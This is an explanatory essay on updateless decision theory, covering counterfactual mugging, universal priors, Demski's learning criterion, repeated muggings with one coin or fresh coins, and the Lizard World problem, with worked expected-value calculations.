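# Can updateless decision theory be given a prior rich enough to learn any decision problem?

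## Updateless decision theory, its prior and the demand that it learn

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent chooses a policy, a complete plan for what to do after every history of observations it might face. The agent ranks policies by expected utility under its prior, the probabilities it held before observing anything, and follows the best one whatever it then observes. Most rival theories are updateful, meaning that the agent first conditions its beliefs on its observations and then picks the action that looks best given the updated beliefs.

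Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed UDT as a way out of several paradoxes in existing theories. UDT depends heavily on its prior. An agent that may face problems nobody described to it in advance needs a prior broad enough to include them, but a broad prior also includes strange worlds in which the agent gains or loses depending on what it does elsewhere. Abram Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, asked whether any prior can be that broad and still let a UDT agent learn from what it sees.

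### Counterfactual mugging

The standard case for UDT is a thought experiment from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a perfectly honest being that predicts choices reliably, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

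Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. After the toss the sums change. An updateful agent that has seen tails gives heads a probability of zero, so paying costs $100, refusing costs nothing, and it refuses. The same agent, asked a minute before the toss, would have wanted to bind itself to pay. Nesov closes off the easy escape of signing a contract beforehand: the agent hears of the game only once the coin has landed, and it will never meet Omega again.

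A UDT agent pays. The policy of paying was worth $4,950 under the prior, and the sight of tails does not alter that figure.

### Two versions of the rule

In 2010, Dai fixed a flaw in the first formulation, now called UDT 1.0, with UDT 1.1. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives formulas for both. Let o be an observation (including whatever the agent remembers), A(o) the actions open to the agent when it observes o, Π the set of all policies, u the agent's utility, E the expectation under the prior, and π∗ the agent's own policy. "Argmax" picks the option with the highest value.

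UDT 1.0: π∗(o) = argmax over a in A(o) of E[ u | π∗(o) = a ]

UDT 1.1: π∗ = argmax over π in Π of E[ u | π∗ = π ]

UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, picking the best response to the present observation o given the agent's uncertainty about what it does in other situations. UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once, then takes the action that policy assigns to the present observation. The agent doesn't condition on having observed o in either formula. An updateful agent would, by maximizing E[ u | o, π∗(o) = a ].

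Demski and colleagues illustrate the difference between UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 with a pair of buttons. An agent must choose red or green, then loses its memory of the choice and must choose again, knowing that this is the second round. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent thinks it picks green in the other round with probability q. Green is then worth 10q and red 5(1 − q), so the agent presses red whenever q is below one third, and it can end up with $5 instead of $10. A UDT 1.1 agent compares the four possible policies, finds that green-green pays most, and presses green. The one-shot mugging involves only one decision, so the two versions agree. From here on, "UDT" means UDT 1.1.

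McAllister points out in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* that the calculation in UDT 1.1 does not depend on any input, so the agent could do it once, remember the chosen policy and never compute an expected utility again.

A UDT agent can still respond to what it sees, because its policy can prescribe different actions after different observations. Often the best policy prescribes the same actions an updateful agent would take. Dai's original post gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the next ball is red and is scored for accuracy. The policy with the best average score is to report the share of red balls among those still in the urn, which is also the answer Bayesian updating gives.

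Demski and colleagues give a condition for this agreement. Let φ stand for the agent's taking some action in one branch, that is, in one of the ways events could go according to the prior. Expected utility then splits into a sum over branches:

E[ u | φ ] = Σ p(o | φ) × E[ u | φ, o ], summed over the branches o.

If the action has a negligible effect on the probability of each branch and on outcomes in the other branches, only the term for the agent's own branch varies with the action, so maximizing the sum leads to the same choice as updating. Counterfactual mugging violates this condition because paying on tails raises the payoff on heads from $0 to $10,000.

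In a variant from the same paper, the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the outset, and Omega lets the agent watch some trial flips before the toss that counts. If Omega responds to heads by asking what the agent would have done on tails after seeing these same trial flips, the best policy is to pay unless the flips put the probability of tails above 100/101. (This threshold is for the stakes above; the paper uses smaller sums.) If Omega instead pays out on heads with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, taken across all the trial flips it might have seen, the best policy is to pay regardless of the flips. In this game, a UDT agent acts on a piece of evidence exactly when Omega's reasoning takes that evidence into account.

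### Environments that depend on the policy

Theories of learning agents usually assume a simpler kind of world. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the standard setup. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, and the history records all three. The environment determines the probability of each next observation from the history and the latest action alone, so what the agent would have done in some other history has no effect.

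Omega does not fit this description, because on heads the agent has taken no relevant action and the payout depends on what it would have done on tails. Representing this requires a policy-dependent environment, a function that takes the history h and the whole policy π and returns a probability for each next observation. An ordinary environment is the special case in which π matters only through the actions the agent has actually taken.

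*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) credits Bell and colleagues (2021) with a formal treatment of such environments for reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards. Bell and colleagues found that agents that learn a value for each action may fail to settle on the best policy in these environments. The difficulty of learning in them is therefore not unique to UDT.

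### Universal priors

A Bayesian agent learns by shifting weight among hypotheses it already holds. If a hypothesis starts with zero weight, no evidence can raise that weight. An agent that must cope with unfamiliar worlds therefore needs a prior that rules out very little. A universal prior gives positive weight to every hypothesis in a very broad class, such as all computable environments, and usually gives more weight to simpler ones.

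The best-known example comes from Ray Solomonoff. Take a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, and feed it a program written by tossing a fair coin for each bit. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* defines Solomonoff's prior M(x) as the probability that the machine's output then begins with the string x. A given program of k bits comes up with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so each extra bit halves its weight. One can also write M as a weighted sum over a vast class of probability models, in which a model μ has weight 2 to the power −K(μ), with K(μ) the length of the shortest program that specifies it. (Some of these models are "defective", meaning that their probabilities may add up to less than one.)

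Solomonoff's prior in this form covers strings of data. For an agent that acts, *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) defines a computable environment as something that takes in an action and outputs a perception. This is still the ordinary kind of environment, whereas a UDT agent needs hypotheses that can take in its policy. Dai's 2009 formulation already had these, because it modeled the world as a program that may call the agent's decision algorithm as a subroutine. In the program for counterfactual mugging, the branch with the payout calls a second routine that predicts what the algorithm would return in the branch where Omega asks for money.

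A universal prior over such programs includes counterfactual mugging and every other arrangement of rewards and predictions that a program can express. Dai went further and suggested that a general decision theory should, by default, have the agent consider all mathematical structures.

### Where the prior comes from

The usual discussion of counterfactual mugging has none of this breadth. Demski observes that people discussing it simply assume the agent's prior matches the probabilities in the problem description. Even that assumption requires an unacknowledged step. The story begins with the coin already showing tails, so to apply UDT, the person posing the problem, not the agent, has to reconstruct an earlier state of belief in which heads and tails each had probability one half.

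An early comment on Nesov's post shows how much a UDT agent's choice can depend on its prior. The commenter invented "No-mega", who is as trustworthy as Omega but pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega's request. Suppose No-mega turns up with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p. With the stakes above, a policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so refusing is better once p passes about 0.33. A UDT agent whose prior puts p at 0.4 will therefore refuse Omega even when it can see that No-mega did not come. The textbook version of the problem implicitly assumes that p is zero.

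Demski asks what it would take for an actual agent to be in the textbook situation. The agent would have lived for some time, learned a fair amount about the world, and gathered enough evidence to be confident that it now faces the problem as described. Its prior would also have to contain nothing else that sways the decision. An updateful agent meets this last condition almost automatically, since strong evidence that it faces Omega leaves rival hypotheses with little weight. A UDT agent does not, because it still gives a hypothesis its original weight after its observations have refuted it. Demski's example of such a hypothesis is a Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward updateful behavior on Earth.

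Thought experiments often include the detail that society has watched Omega for years and has never known it to predict wrongly. This usually serves to help a reluctant reader accept the premise. For Demski it matters more, because a real agent would have to learn from such a record which problem it was in. If UDT does not allow such learning, then the claim that it solves counterfactual mugging is, in Demski's words, "somewhat imaginary".

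The complaint seems fair, but it applies only to the step from "UDT gives the right answer under this prior" to "an agent running UDT would give the right answer if this happened to it", not to the calculation of $4,950.

### The learning criterion and Eventual Learning

To say precisely what learning would mean here, let P₀ be the agent's prior and let Pₙ be that prior updated on the first n observations the agent actually receives:

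Pₙ(X) = P₀(X | o₁, …, oₙ).

Running UDT with Pₙ in place of P₀ gives an agent that is updateful about its first n observations and updateless about everything later. If Omega's coin showed tails within those n observations, Pₙ assigns heads probability zero and the agent refuses to pay. If the toss comes afterwards, both outcomes still have positive probability under Pₙ and the agent pays.

Demski's learning criterion, which Demski calls "Learning-UDT", reads as follows:

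*For every n there is a time tₙ such that, for every time t from tₙ onward, the agent's decision at t maximizes expected utility under Pₙ.*

The order of the quantifiers lets the time tₙ depend on n and come arbitrarily late, so the criterion sets no speed for learning. But the agreement with Pₙ must hold at all times from tₙ on.

The criterion includes the case n = 0, so an agent that meets it must eventually act as UDT recommends under the original prior. Apart from some early decisions, it is therefore a UDT agent in the ordinary sense. It must also eventually act as UDT recommends under P₁, P₂ and so on. After the latest of the times t₀ to tₙ, each decision must be optimal under every one of P₀, P₁, …, Pₙ. For an agent that follows UDT from the start, the criterion becomes a condition on the prior, that UDT must recommend the same late decisions under the original prior and its updated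 versions. A single mugging cannot violate this condition, because the criterion allows any finite number of early disagreements. A recurring disagreement can violate it, for example if Omega returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss.

Demski also states a looser principle, Eventual Learning:

*There is a function f, increasing without bound, such that at every time t the agent obeys UDT with the prior Pₘ, where m = f(t).*

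"Without bound" means that for every n there is a time after which f(t) is at least n, so every observation eventually enters the agent's beliefs permanently. With f(t) = t, the agent is fully updateful. With f(t) = ⌊√t⌋, an agent at time 100 has updated on its first ten observations and is updateless about the other ninety. Such an agent can pay Omega when the coin was flipped recently and refuse when it was flipped long ago.

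An agent need not keep agreeing with P₀ to satisfy Eventual Learning. It can satisfy the criterion by abandoning UDT's original recommendations, so the criterion is a possible replacement for UDT as well as a test of it. Demski does not endorse it as a norm of rationality and uses it mainly to show how easily a UDT agent can fail to learn.

According to Demski, an agent that satisfies both UDT and Eventual Learning also meets the learning criterion, but as stated this needs a further assumption. In one counterexample, there are three equally likely branches, and an agent in one of them chooses Y or Z every day. Its own branch pays 1 for each Z it chooses. A second branch, which its first observation rules out, pays 10 for each of those Zs. The third branch, which its next observation rules out, pays 10 for each Y. Z beats Y by 11 to 10 under P₀, and by 1 to 0 under P₂ and every later prior,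 but Y beats Z by 10 to 1 every day under P₁. An agent that always picks Z obeys UDT and satisfies Eventual Learning with an f that jumps from 0 to 2. It fails the learning criterion because it never switches to Y, the better choice under P₁. For a UDT agent, the learning criterion is stricter than Eventual Learning, and it is the criterion Demski uses in the question about the prior.

### The open question

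Demski published the question on the AI Alignment Forum on August 12, 2024. It has two parts, and both are conditions on the same prior:

- **Richness condition:** the prior lets the agent learn a wide class of decision problems, counterfactual muggings among them.
- **Learning criterion:** the ordinary UDT procedure, using this prior, satisfies the criterion above.

The word "ordinary" means that the agent must go on maximizing expected utility under P₀, so the learning has to come from what P₀ contains. This rules out the easy answer of changing the decision rule so that the agent gradually updates, as Eventual Learning would.

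The criterion is easy to meet if the prior need not be rich. Under a prior where no branch depends on what the agent does in another, UDT and updating recommend the same decisions, so a fully updateful agent meets the criterion. But that agent has no hypothesis on which paying Omega could ever earn it anything, and it will never learn to pay. Demski makes a broader claim, that any agent which uses Pₙ at time n meets the criterion despite being completely updateful, because the definition doesn't constrain the rate of learning. Strictly, this fails when Omega keeps returning about the same coin, because such an agent keeps refusing to pay while P₀ keeps recommending payment, which violates the criterion at n = 0.

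It is also easy to find a prior under which a UDT agent pays Omega. The textbook prior, with one fair coin and one honest Omega, is enough. But that prior fits only one problem, so an agent that has it can't learn which problem it faces. If No-mega took Omega's place, the agent would have no hypothesis to describe what was happening. A universal prior fixes this by adding every other hypothesis, but these include all the possibilities that the textbook prior left out, and a UDT agent never discards them.

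A prior that met both conditions would have to let the agent learn at a moderate pace. Demski points out that UDT with such a prior could not be equivalent to using Pₙ at time n, since an agent that updated so fast would refuse every mugging as soon as it saw tails. Demski has in mind an agent that meets Omega many times, with a new coin each time, and eventually learns to hand over the $100 when asked. Demski left open whether anyone can construct a prior that produces this behavior, adding only that the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor had probably made some progress.

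## Repeated counterfactual mugging with one coin and with fresh coins

An agent can learn from a game only if that game, or a similar one, repeats. Omega can repeat counterfactual mugging every week with the same coin or with a new one each time. A UDT agent that trusts the textbook probabilities pays every week in both versions, but it satisfies the learning criterion only with new coins.

### One coin, reused forever

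*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* opens with the one-coin version. Omega explains the game, reports that the coin landed tails and asks for $100, and the agent pays. A week later Omega asks again and says it is using the same toss. In the third week the agent learns that Omega will come every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would also have come every week, simulated what the agent does after tails, and given the agent $10,000 in every week in which the simulated agent paid.

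Demski assumes that the agent can afford the payments, that it values every dollar equally, and that it discounts later money so that the infinite total stays finite. Let γ be the weekly discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, and let xₜ be 1 if the agent's policy is to pay in week t on tails and 0 if it is to refuse. Under the original prior P₀, the policy is worth

Σ γᵗ × xₜ × (½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100) = Σ γᵗ × xₜ × $4,950, summed over all weeks t.

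Each week of paying raises a policy's expected value, so the best policy pays every week and the worst never pays. Policies that pay in only some weeks fall in between.

Updating on the first week changes the sum. P₁ gives heads a probability of zero, so the same policy is worth

Σ γᵗ × xₜ × (−$100),

and the best policy never pays. Omega's later visits bring no news about the coin, so P₂, P₃ and all later priors lead to the same policy as P₁.

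| One coin, landed tails | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Later weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy under P₀ | pay | pay | pay | pay | pay |
| Best policy under P₁ | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Best policy under Pₙ, for any n above 1 | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |

If the coin lands tails, no behavior satisfies the criterion, whether or not the agent follows UDT. For n = 0, the criterion requires a week t₀ after which every decision is optimal under P₀, so from then on the agent must pay. For n = 1, it requires a week t₁ after which every decision is optimal under P₁, so from then on the agent must refuse. In any week later than t₀ and t₁, the agent would have to both pay and refuse. On heads the agent has nothing to decide, so the conflict doesn't arise.

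Discounting does not remove the conflict. A refusal in week 1,000 may cost almost nothing when discounted back to the start, but the criterion requires the best decision, not a nearly best one. A looser criterion that ignored small losses of discounted money would let the agent stop paying after a while. It would also allow almost any other behavior in the distant future, so it would be a weak test of learning.

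Eventual Learning is the rule that the agent's prior is updated on old observations after a delay. Demski notes that an agent following it must eventually stop paying in this game. For example, if the agent at week t uses the prior updated on the first ⌊t/100⌋ weeks, it pays 99 times, for a total of $9,900, and refuses from week 100 on. In the heads branch, the same behavior would have earned $990,000.

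### A new coin every week

In the other version, Omega tosses a new fair coin each week. On tails it asks the agent for $100, and on heads it pays the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid had the coin landed tails that week, given the same earlier weeks.

Under P₀, paying is again worth $4,950 a week, whatever happened in earlier weeks, so the best policy is to always pay. Under Pₙ, the agent knows how the first n coins landed, but each later coin still has an even chance of landing heads. Paying in any week after week n is therefore still worth $4,950.

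The table shows the best policies for an agent whose first four coins all land tails. For a week the agent has already updated on, the entry shows which policy would have been best in hindsight.

| A new coin each week, four tails | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Later weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy under P₀ | pay | pay | pay | pay | pay |
| Best policy under P₁ | refuse | pay | pay | pay | pay |
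| Best policy under P₂ | refuse | refuse | pay | pay | pay |
| Best policy under P₃ | refuse | refuse | refuse | pay | pay |
| Best policy under P₄ | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | pay |

Each row switches to "pay" in the week after the last one the agent has updated on, and stays there. An agent that pays every week therefore meets the criterion, because for any n it acts optimally under Pₙ from week tₙ = n + 1 onward. A fully updateful agent refuses every week because it uses P₁ in week 1, P₂ in week 2, and so on, and every entry on that diagonal of the table is "refuse". An agent that updates even one week behind its observations pays.

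The two versions differ in how likely a paying agent is to lose money. With fresh coins, a single heads covers a hundred payments, so within the first hundred weeks a paying agent has lost money only if it has seen no heads. The chance of that after ten weeks is 1 in 1,024. Branches in which paying loses money soon become very rare, and an agent that knows its past can still expect to gain from future payments, just as it could at the start. With one coin, the chance that a paying agent has lost money stays at one half.

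People who reject updatelessness can also have a reason to pay in the new-coin version. The counterfactual mugging entry on LessWrong, the online forum that hosts much of this literature, reports an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed the rival timeless decision theory. He argued that an agent facing the problem repeatedly should pay because this improves its chance of receiving $10,000 in the next round. The entry adds that paying also seems to be the right choice under causal decision theory, which ranks actions by their effects. This argument works if Omega predicts future behavior partly from past behavior, so that paying builds a reputation. It fails in the version above, because a payout depends only on what the agent would have done with that week's coin. It also fails in the one-coin version, because after tails no round ever has a payout.

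Independent coins satisfy the criterion only if Omega also ignores what the agent would have done after other runs of earlier flips, which is why the description of its rule includes the phrase "after the same earlier weeks". Suppose that on heads Omega instead pays $10,000 times the agent's chance of paying that week, averaged over every possible run of earlier flips. Under P₀ the best policy still always pays. After n weeks, however, the agent's actual run of flips is 2ⁿ times as probable under Pₙ as under P₀, so the expected cost of paying after that run is 2ⁿ times as large, while the run's share in Omega's average is unchanged. Paying is then best under Pₙ only while 2ⁿ × $100 is less than $10,000, which holds up to n = 6. From n = 7 on, the best policy under Pₙ refuses in every later week, and the criterion fails as it did with one coin.

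### What "arbitrary" can mean

An agent can fail the criterion even if the one-coin problem is only part of its prior. Suppose the prior gives the problem positive weight w, and no other hypothesis makes anything depend on whether the agent pays in this situation. Refusing in week t then costs w × γᵗ × $4,950 under P₀. This cost is positive however small w is, so the best policy under P₀ still pays forever on tails, while the best policy under P₁ still refuses. Any prior that gives the problem positive weight, with nothing to offset that weight, therefore fails the criterion in the tails branch.

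Adding the new-coin problem to the prior does not help. Suppose Omega never reveals which game it is playing, and the agent gives the one-coin game a weight of 1 percent and the new-coin game 99 percent. If tails comes up every week, P₀ favors paying throughout, because both games reward it. Under P₁, paying in week t after nothing but tails is worth, before discounting,

0.99 × $4,950 / 2ᵗ⁻² − 0.01 × $100.

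The first term shrinks because an unbroken run of tails becomes less likely with each new coin. The sum turns negative in week 15, and P₀ and P₁ disagree from then on.

Once the agent has seen both heads and tails, however, it knows that the coins are fresh, and all its priors agree from some week on. The failure occurs in a branch that the prior gives a probability of only 0.5 percent. Demski does not say whether a good prior must satisfy the criterion in every branch or only in nearly all of them, in which case this prior would pass. Even so, an agent in the one-coin game, with the coin on tails, would never learn to stop paying.

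An offsetting hypothesis can restore agreement between P₀ and P₁. In this hypothesis, No-mega, who rewards people for refusing Omega, comes every week in Omega's place. If the hypothesis has more than about half the weight of the one-coin game, the best policy under P₀ is to refuse Omega forever. P₀ and P₁ then agree and the agent meets the criterion, but it hasn't learned anything, because its observations play no part in the choice.

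In a footnote to *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski describes the desired prior as rich enough to learn about "arbitrary decision problems like counterfactual mugging". If "arbitrary" covers every describable problem, it includes the one-coin mugging, and the answer is no unless something offsets the problem it poses. The proof is short and uses no facts about universal priors. The weaker goal in the main text is good behavior in "some nice rich class of situations" that includes counterfactual muggings. Whether a prior can achieve this is still open, and an answer would have to specify which situations belong to the class and what justifies excluding the one-coin mugging. One candidate criterion is a limit on how long an event can keep mattering across branches.

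A universal prior gives the one-coin game a fair amount of weight, because a program for it is little more than a program for a single mugging with an instruction to repeat the request.

### What an agent can learn from being mugged

The richness condition also requires that the agent be able to learn that it is facing Omega. With fresh coins it has some evidence for this, because it sees both outcomes many times.

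First, an agent that sees fresh tosses can check whether they are fair. Demski proposes a definition, which Demski calls somewhat frequentist, that counts a toss as fair if it naturally belongs to a sequence of tosses whose share of heads seems to settle near one half and which has no other pattern the agent can exploit. Weekly tosses form such a sequence, but a single toss reused forever does not, so in that case the agent has to get its probability of one half entirely from its prior or from what it knows about other coins.

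It can also check Omega's promise. In a heads week the agent cannot watch itself being asked for $100, but it can consult its own policy, see what it would have done, and compare this with whether the money arrived. Suppose the agent can't tell whether its visitor is Omega or No-mega, who in this example also asks for $100 on tails but on heads pays only those who would have refused. Let the prior give Omega 60 percent and No-mega 40 percent. Until the first heads, a policy of paying is worth

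0.6 × $4,950 − 0.4 × $50 = $2,950 a week,

and a policy of refusing is worth 0.4 × $5,000 = $2,000. The first heads then settles who the visitor is. If the money arrives, the agent should go on paying. If not, it should refuse from then on and collect from No-mega instead.

The best policy under P₀ is therefore to pay until the first heads and base every later choice on the result. An agent that follows this policy learns in the ordinary sense without ever updating its prior. It can do so because neither visitor's payouts depend on what the agent would do in a history that the evidence has ruled out.

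It is harder to distinguish Omega from a philanthropist who gives $10,000 on heads to everyone, whether or not they would pay, because an agent that always pays sees the same results from both. To tell them apart, the agent must adopt a policy of refusing in some weeks and see whether it still gets the money when the coin lands heads in one of those weeks. Each such week costs $4,950 on average if the visitor is Omega. If the visitor is the philanthropist, learning this saves the agent an average of only $50 a week, because it can stop paying. A sufficiently patient agent might run the test anyway, but an impatient one would reasonably skip it.

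If the single coin landed tails, the agent can't make any of these checks. It gets the same weekly request for $100 whether it faces Omega, No-mega or a swindler who has never paid anyone. After a thousand weeks it has no more evidence about what would have happened on heads than it had after the first, so its dealings with Omega will never correct a prior that was wrong about this.

A one-off mugging leaves the same gap in the agent's evidence. If the agent sees one toss land tails and never meets Omega again, it learns nothing from the encounter about how Omega treats people on heads or how well Omega predicts them. It could still learn these things by watching Omega play with other people, or from witnesses whose reports have proved reliable. These other games form a series of new-coin muggings spread across many players. Without such a series, the agent has to rely on what Omega tells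 it.

### Whether paying forever is a mistake

Demski expects many readers to grow uneasy as the weeks pass. At first the heads branch may feel like a real possibility, but by the hundredth week the agent may feel foolish for giving up so much money for a world that never happened.

Several commenters on the post did not share this reaction and would go on paying. One calculated that 2,600 weekly visits over a remaining lifetime of fifty years would cost $260,000 on tails and bring in $26 million on heads, still a very good bet at even odds. The same commenter thought the real difficulty was trusting someone who hadn't mentioned the later payments in advance. Another saw no difference between the repeated mugging and a single one in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. A third pointed out that the agent learns nothing relevant as the weeks pass, so a single mugging for higher stakes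 could make the same point.

The agent facing Omega is in much the same position as someone who has lost a bet that nobody can enforce. The loser of a bet pays because they would have been paid had they won. If they agreed to pay in weekly installments, they owe the hundredth installment just as much as the first.

Demski conceded in the discussion that the story mostly persuades people who already share the intuition. He came to think Lizard World, where the inhabitants reward updateful behavior on Earth, was a better example.

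The commenters seem right about the hundredth week. Nothing the agent observes between the first visit and the hundredth bears on the coin, so evidence cannot explain why it should pay at first and stop later. Someone who objects to the hundredth payment on the ground that the coin landed tails has the same objection to the first. (A bargain between the two branches could justify paying only some of the time, but it would do so because the total had grown large, not because the agent had learned something.)

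Demski's reply to an imaginary critic is a better argument than the feeling of foolishness. The critic says that UDT gives up money in one branch only for a good reason, which is a larger gain in another. Demski answers that a reason based on the prior is not automatically a good one. If heads really had an even chance and Omega really would have paid, the commenters' arithmetic settles the matter. But an agent that had to start from a broad prior has no assurance of either, and it will never get any in the one-coin game.

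Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, argued more generally in a December 2025 comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that no agent can both stick perfectly to its prior and learn. Learning eventually requires moving to something like a posterior, the beliefs an agent has after updating, and an agent can't do this while its choices stay tied forever to a world that didn't happen. Kosoy compares this to the problem of traps, mistakes from which an agent can never recover. An agent wary of a possible trap has to rely on its prior to decide whether to go near it, and if it stays away, it never finds out what it might have gained.

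The one-coin game supports Kosoy's claim, but the new-coin game is a counterexample if the claim is meant to cover every prior. In the new-coin game, the agent always follows P₀ and still learns whether its visitor is Omega or No-mega. Kosoy's argument depends on the word "forever", because sticking to the prior blocks learning only where the branches stay linked forever. Kosoy thinks agents should stick to their prior about physical facts and learn about logical ones, such as the digits of π. For a coin that Omega has physically tossed, this seems to mean that the agent should keep paying.

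## Lizard World: rewards elsewhere for behavior here

The prior in the new-coin game contained only worlds in which someone comes every week and tosses a coin. Lizard World has inhabitants who care what the agent would do on Earth, but no visitor or coin. Adding it to the prior can undo the learning.

### The lizards' offer

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a prior that gives the agent a 50 percent chance of ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updateful behavior for its own sake and richly reward any agent whose policy matches what an updateful agent would do. They therefore reward agents that would refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth.

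The lizards have to ignore the agent's response to their own offer and judge only the rest of its policy. An agent that refuses Omega to earn their reward is responding to a kind of counterfactual mugging, because it gives something up on Earth and benefits only in Lizard World. An updateful agent on Earth would never act for that reason.

Let p be the prior weight of Lizard World, 1 − p the weight of Earth, and R the lizards' reward in dollars. Suppose that Omega comes to Earth once, with the usual stakes, and that the lizards pay only if the agent would refuse on Earth whatever it had seen there. A policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × R, so a UDT agent refuses when

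R > $4,950 × (1 − p) / p.

At p = 0.5, any reward above $4,950 is enough. At p = 0.001, the fraction equals 999, so the reward must exceed $4,945,050. A smaller weight requires a larger reward, but for any positive weight some finite reward is enough.

The lizards must also offer more if Omega comes more often. If Omega visits weekly, with a new coin flip each time and a weekly discount factor of 0.999, always paying is worth $4,950 / 0.001 = $4.95 million on Earth. A single reward for never paying then has to exceed $4.95 million at p = 0.5 and about $4.95 billion at p = 0.001. In decisions where UDT and updating agree anyway, such as guessing the next ball from the urn, pleasing the lizards doesn't reduce the payoff on Earth, so they make no difference.

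The same reasoning leads a UDT agent to pay Omega. The agent gives up $100 after tails because heads had an even chance, and it gives up $4,950 on Earth because Lizard World also had an even chance. Someone who accepts the first sacrifice can object to the second only by objecting to the prior.

Fifty percent is far too high a probability for Lizard World, but the agent can't leave it out. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, explains that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. Demski adds that the usual broad priors, such as Solomonoff's, give non-negligible probability to many crazy worlds.

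### What the evidence changes

An agent on Earth soon has overwhelming evidence of where it is. Suppose each day brings observations that are ten times as likely on Earth as in Lizard World. If the two start with equal weight, the probability of Lizard World after n days is

1 / (1 + 10ⁿ),

which tends to zero. (A single observation that is impossible in Lizard World would take it to zero at once.)

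For a single mugging, the table compares a UDT agent with one that updates on this evidence but remains updateless about Omega's coin. The last two columns show how large the lizards' reward must be for each agent to refuse Omega.

| Days on Earth | Updated probability of Lizard World | Reward needed, updating on location | Reward needed, UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| 1 | 0.09 | $49,500 | $4,950 |
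| 3 | 0.001 | $4.95 million | $4,950 |
| 6 | 0.000001 | $4.95 billion | $4,950 |

The UDT agent can calculate the second column and answer correctly if asked where it is, but it doesn't use the updated probability to choose its policy.

The agent would forfeit the lizards' reward if it planned to pay Omega once it had seen enough evidence of Earth. The lizards reward the agent for refusing to pay on Earth, which is exactly where it would see that evidence.

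Weekly muggings with fresh coins, which satisfied the learning criterion before, violate it once the lizards offer a large enough reward. P₀ then recommends refusing forever, while the prior updated on enough evidence of Earth recommends paying in every later week. The agent forgoes an average of $4,950 a week for the sake of a world that it knows it isn't in. (If the lizards cared only about the first ten muggings, the agent could start paying at the eleventh and meet the criterion, which is why limiting such links is one proposed remedy.)

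An agent that follows Eventual Learning avoids the loss. It knows it is on Earth because it has updated on last year's observations, and it still pays Omega because it has not yet updated on this week's coin. But following Eventual Learning means giving up ordinary UDT, and Demski's question rules out doing that.

### Gods who forbid apples

A commenter on the post asked whether any of this was special to UDT. An ordinary Bayesian agent might start out thinking it likely that a god who otherwise never intervenes will reward it after death for not eating apples, and so avoid apples all its life. The commenter couldn't see how this differed in principle from refusing Omega to please someone in another branch, and asked why a reasonable prior wouldn't solve both problems by giving such beings little weight.

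Demski replied that UDT is significantly worse off because it faces both the problem of gods, which he calls the heaven/hell problem, and the lizard world problem, which he thinks is less tractable. An updateful agent has several ways of dealing with gods, but he argues that none of them helps UDT with the lizard world problem.

A hypothesis's likelihood function determines how its probability changes with the evidence. For example, the hypothesis that a god answers prayers loses probability each time a prayer goes unanswered. But for a UDT agent, only the prior probability matters, as in the last column of the table.

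The commenter's example is a good one, though, because an agent would observe the same things whether there was a god who never intervenes or no god at all. Likelihoods therefore don't help the updateful agent here either. But for all that agent knows, the god who forbids apples may exist, whereas the UDT agent obeys the lizards even though it knows it isn't in Lizard World. The UDT agent has to weigh hypotheses that the evidence has refuted as well as those that have survived, which seems enough to justify Demski's "significantly worse".

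A simplicity prior is another defense against gods. Demski mostly trusts it either to give such hypotheses sensible likelihoods or to penalize them for being longer to describe. His concerns include simulation attacks, in which agents inside a hypothesis run simulations to manipulate whoever is using the prior. He doubts that simplicity helps much against lizards.

The arithmetic bears him out. In the two-world example, Earth had all the weight that Lizard World lacked. In a universal prior, Earth is one hypothesis among a vast number, and a UDT agent never shifts weight onto it. If w(L) is the prior weight of Lizard World and w(E) that of Earth with Omega, the agent refuses when

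w(L) × R > w(E) × $4,950.

The reward needed therefore depends on how simple Lizard World is compared with Earth. The lizards must offer about $5.2 billion if their world's shortest program is 20 bits longer than Earth's, but half a cent is enough if it is 20 bits shorter. Large rewards can also have short descriptions, since writing "10 to the power 100" takes hardly more room than writing "5 billion". Without a cap on utility, a reward can easily outgrow the probability penalty for describing it.

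Demski argues in a footnote that lizards who care about Earth need not be the more complex hypothesis. They might reward or punish behavior in a great many worlds, in which case their program wouldn't need a description of Earth to single it out. He adds that if utility is bounded, spreading rewards over many worlds arguably weakens the reward that depends on Earth, which is as reassuring as a lower prior weight would be. But he suggests the lizards could avoid this by rewarding only agents that refuse counterfactual muggings in every other world.

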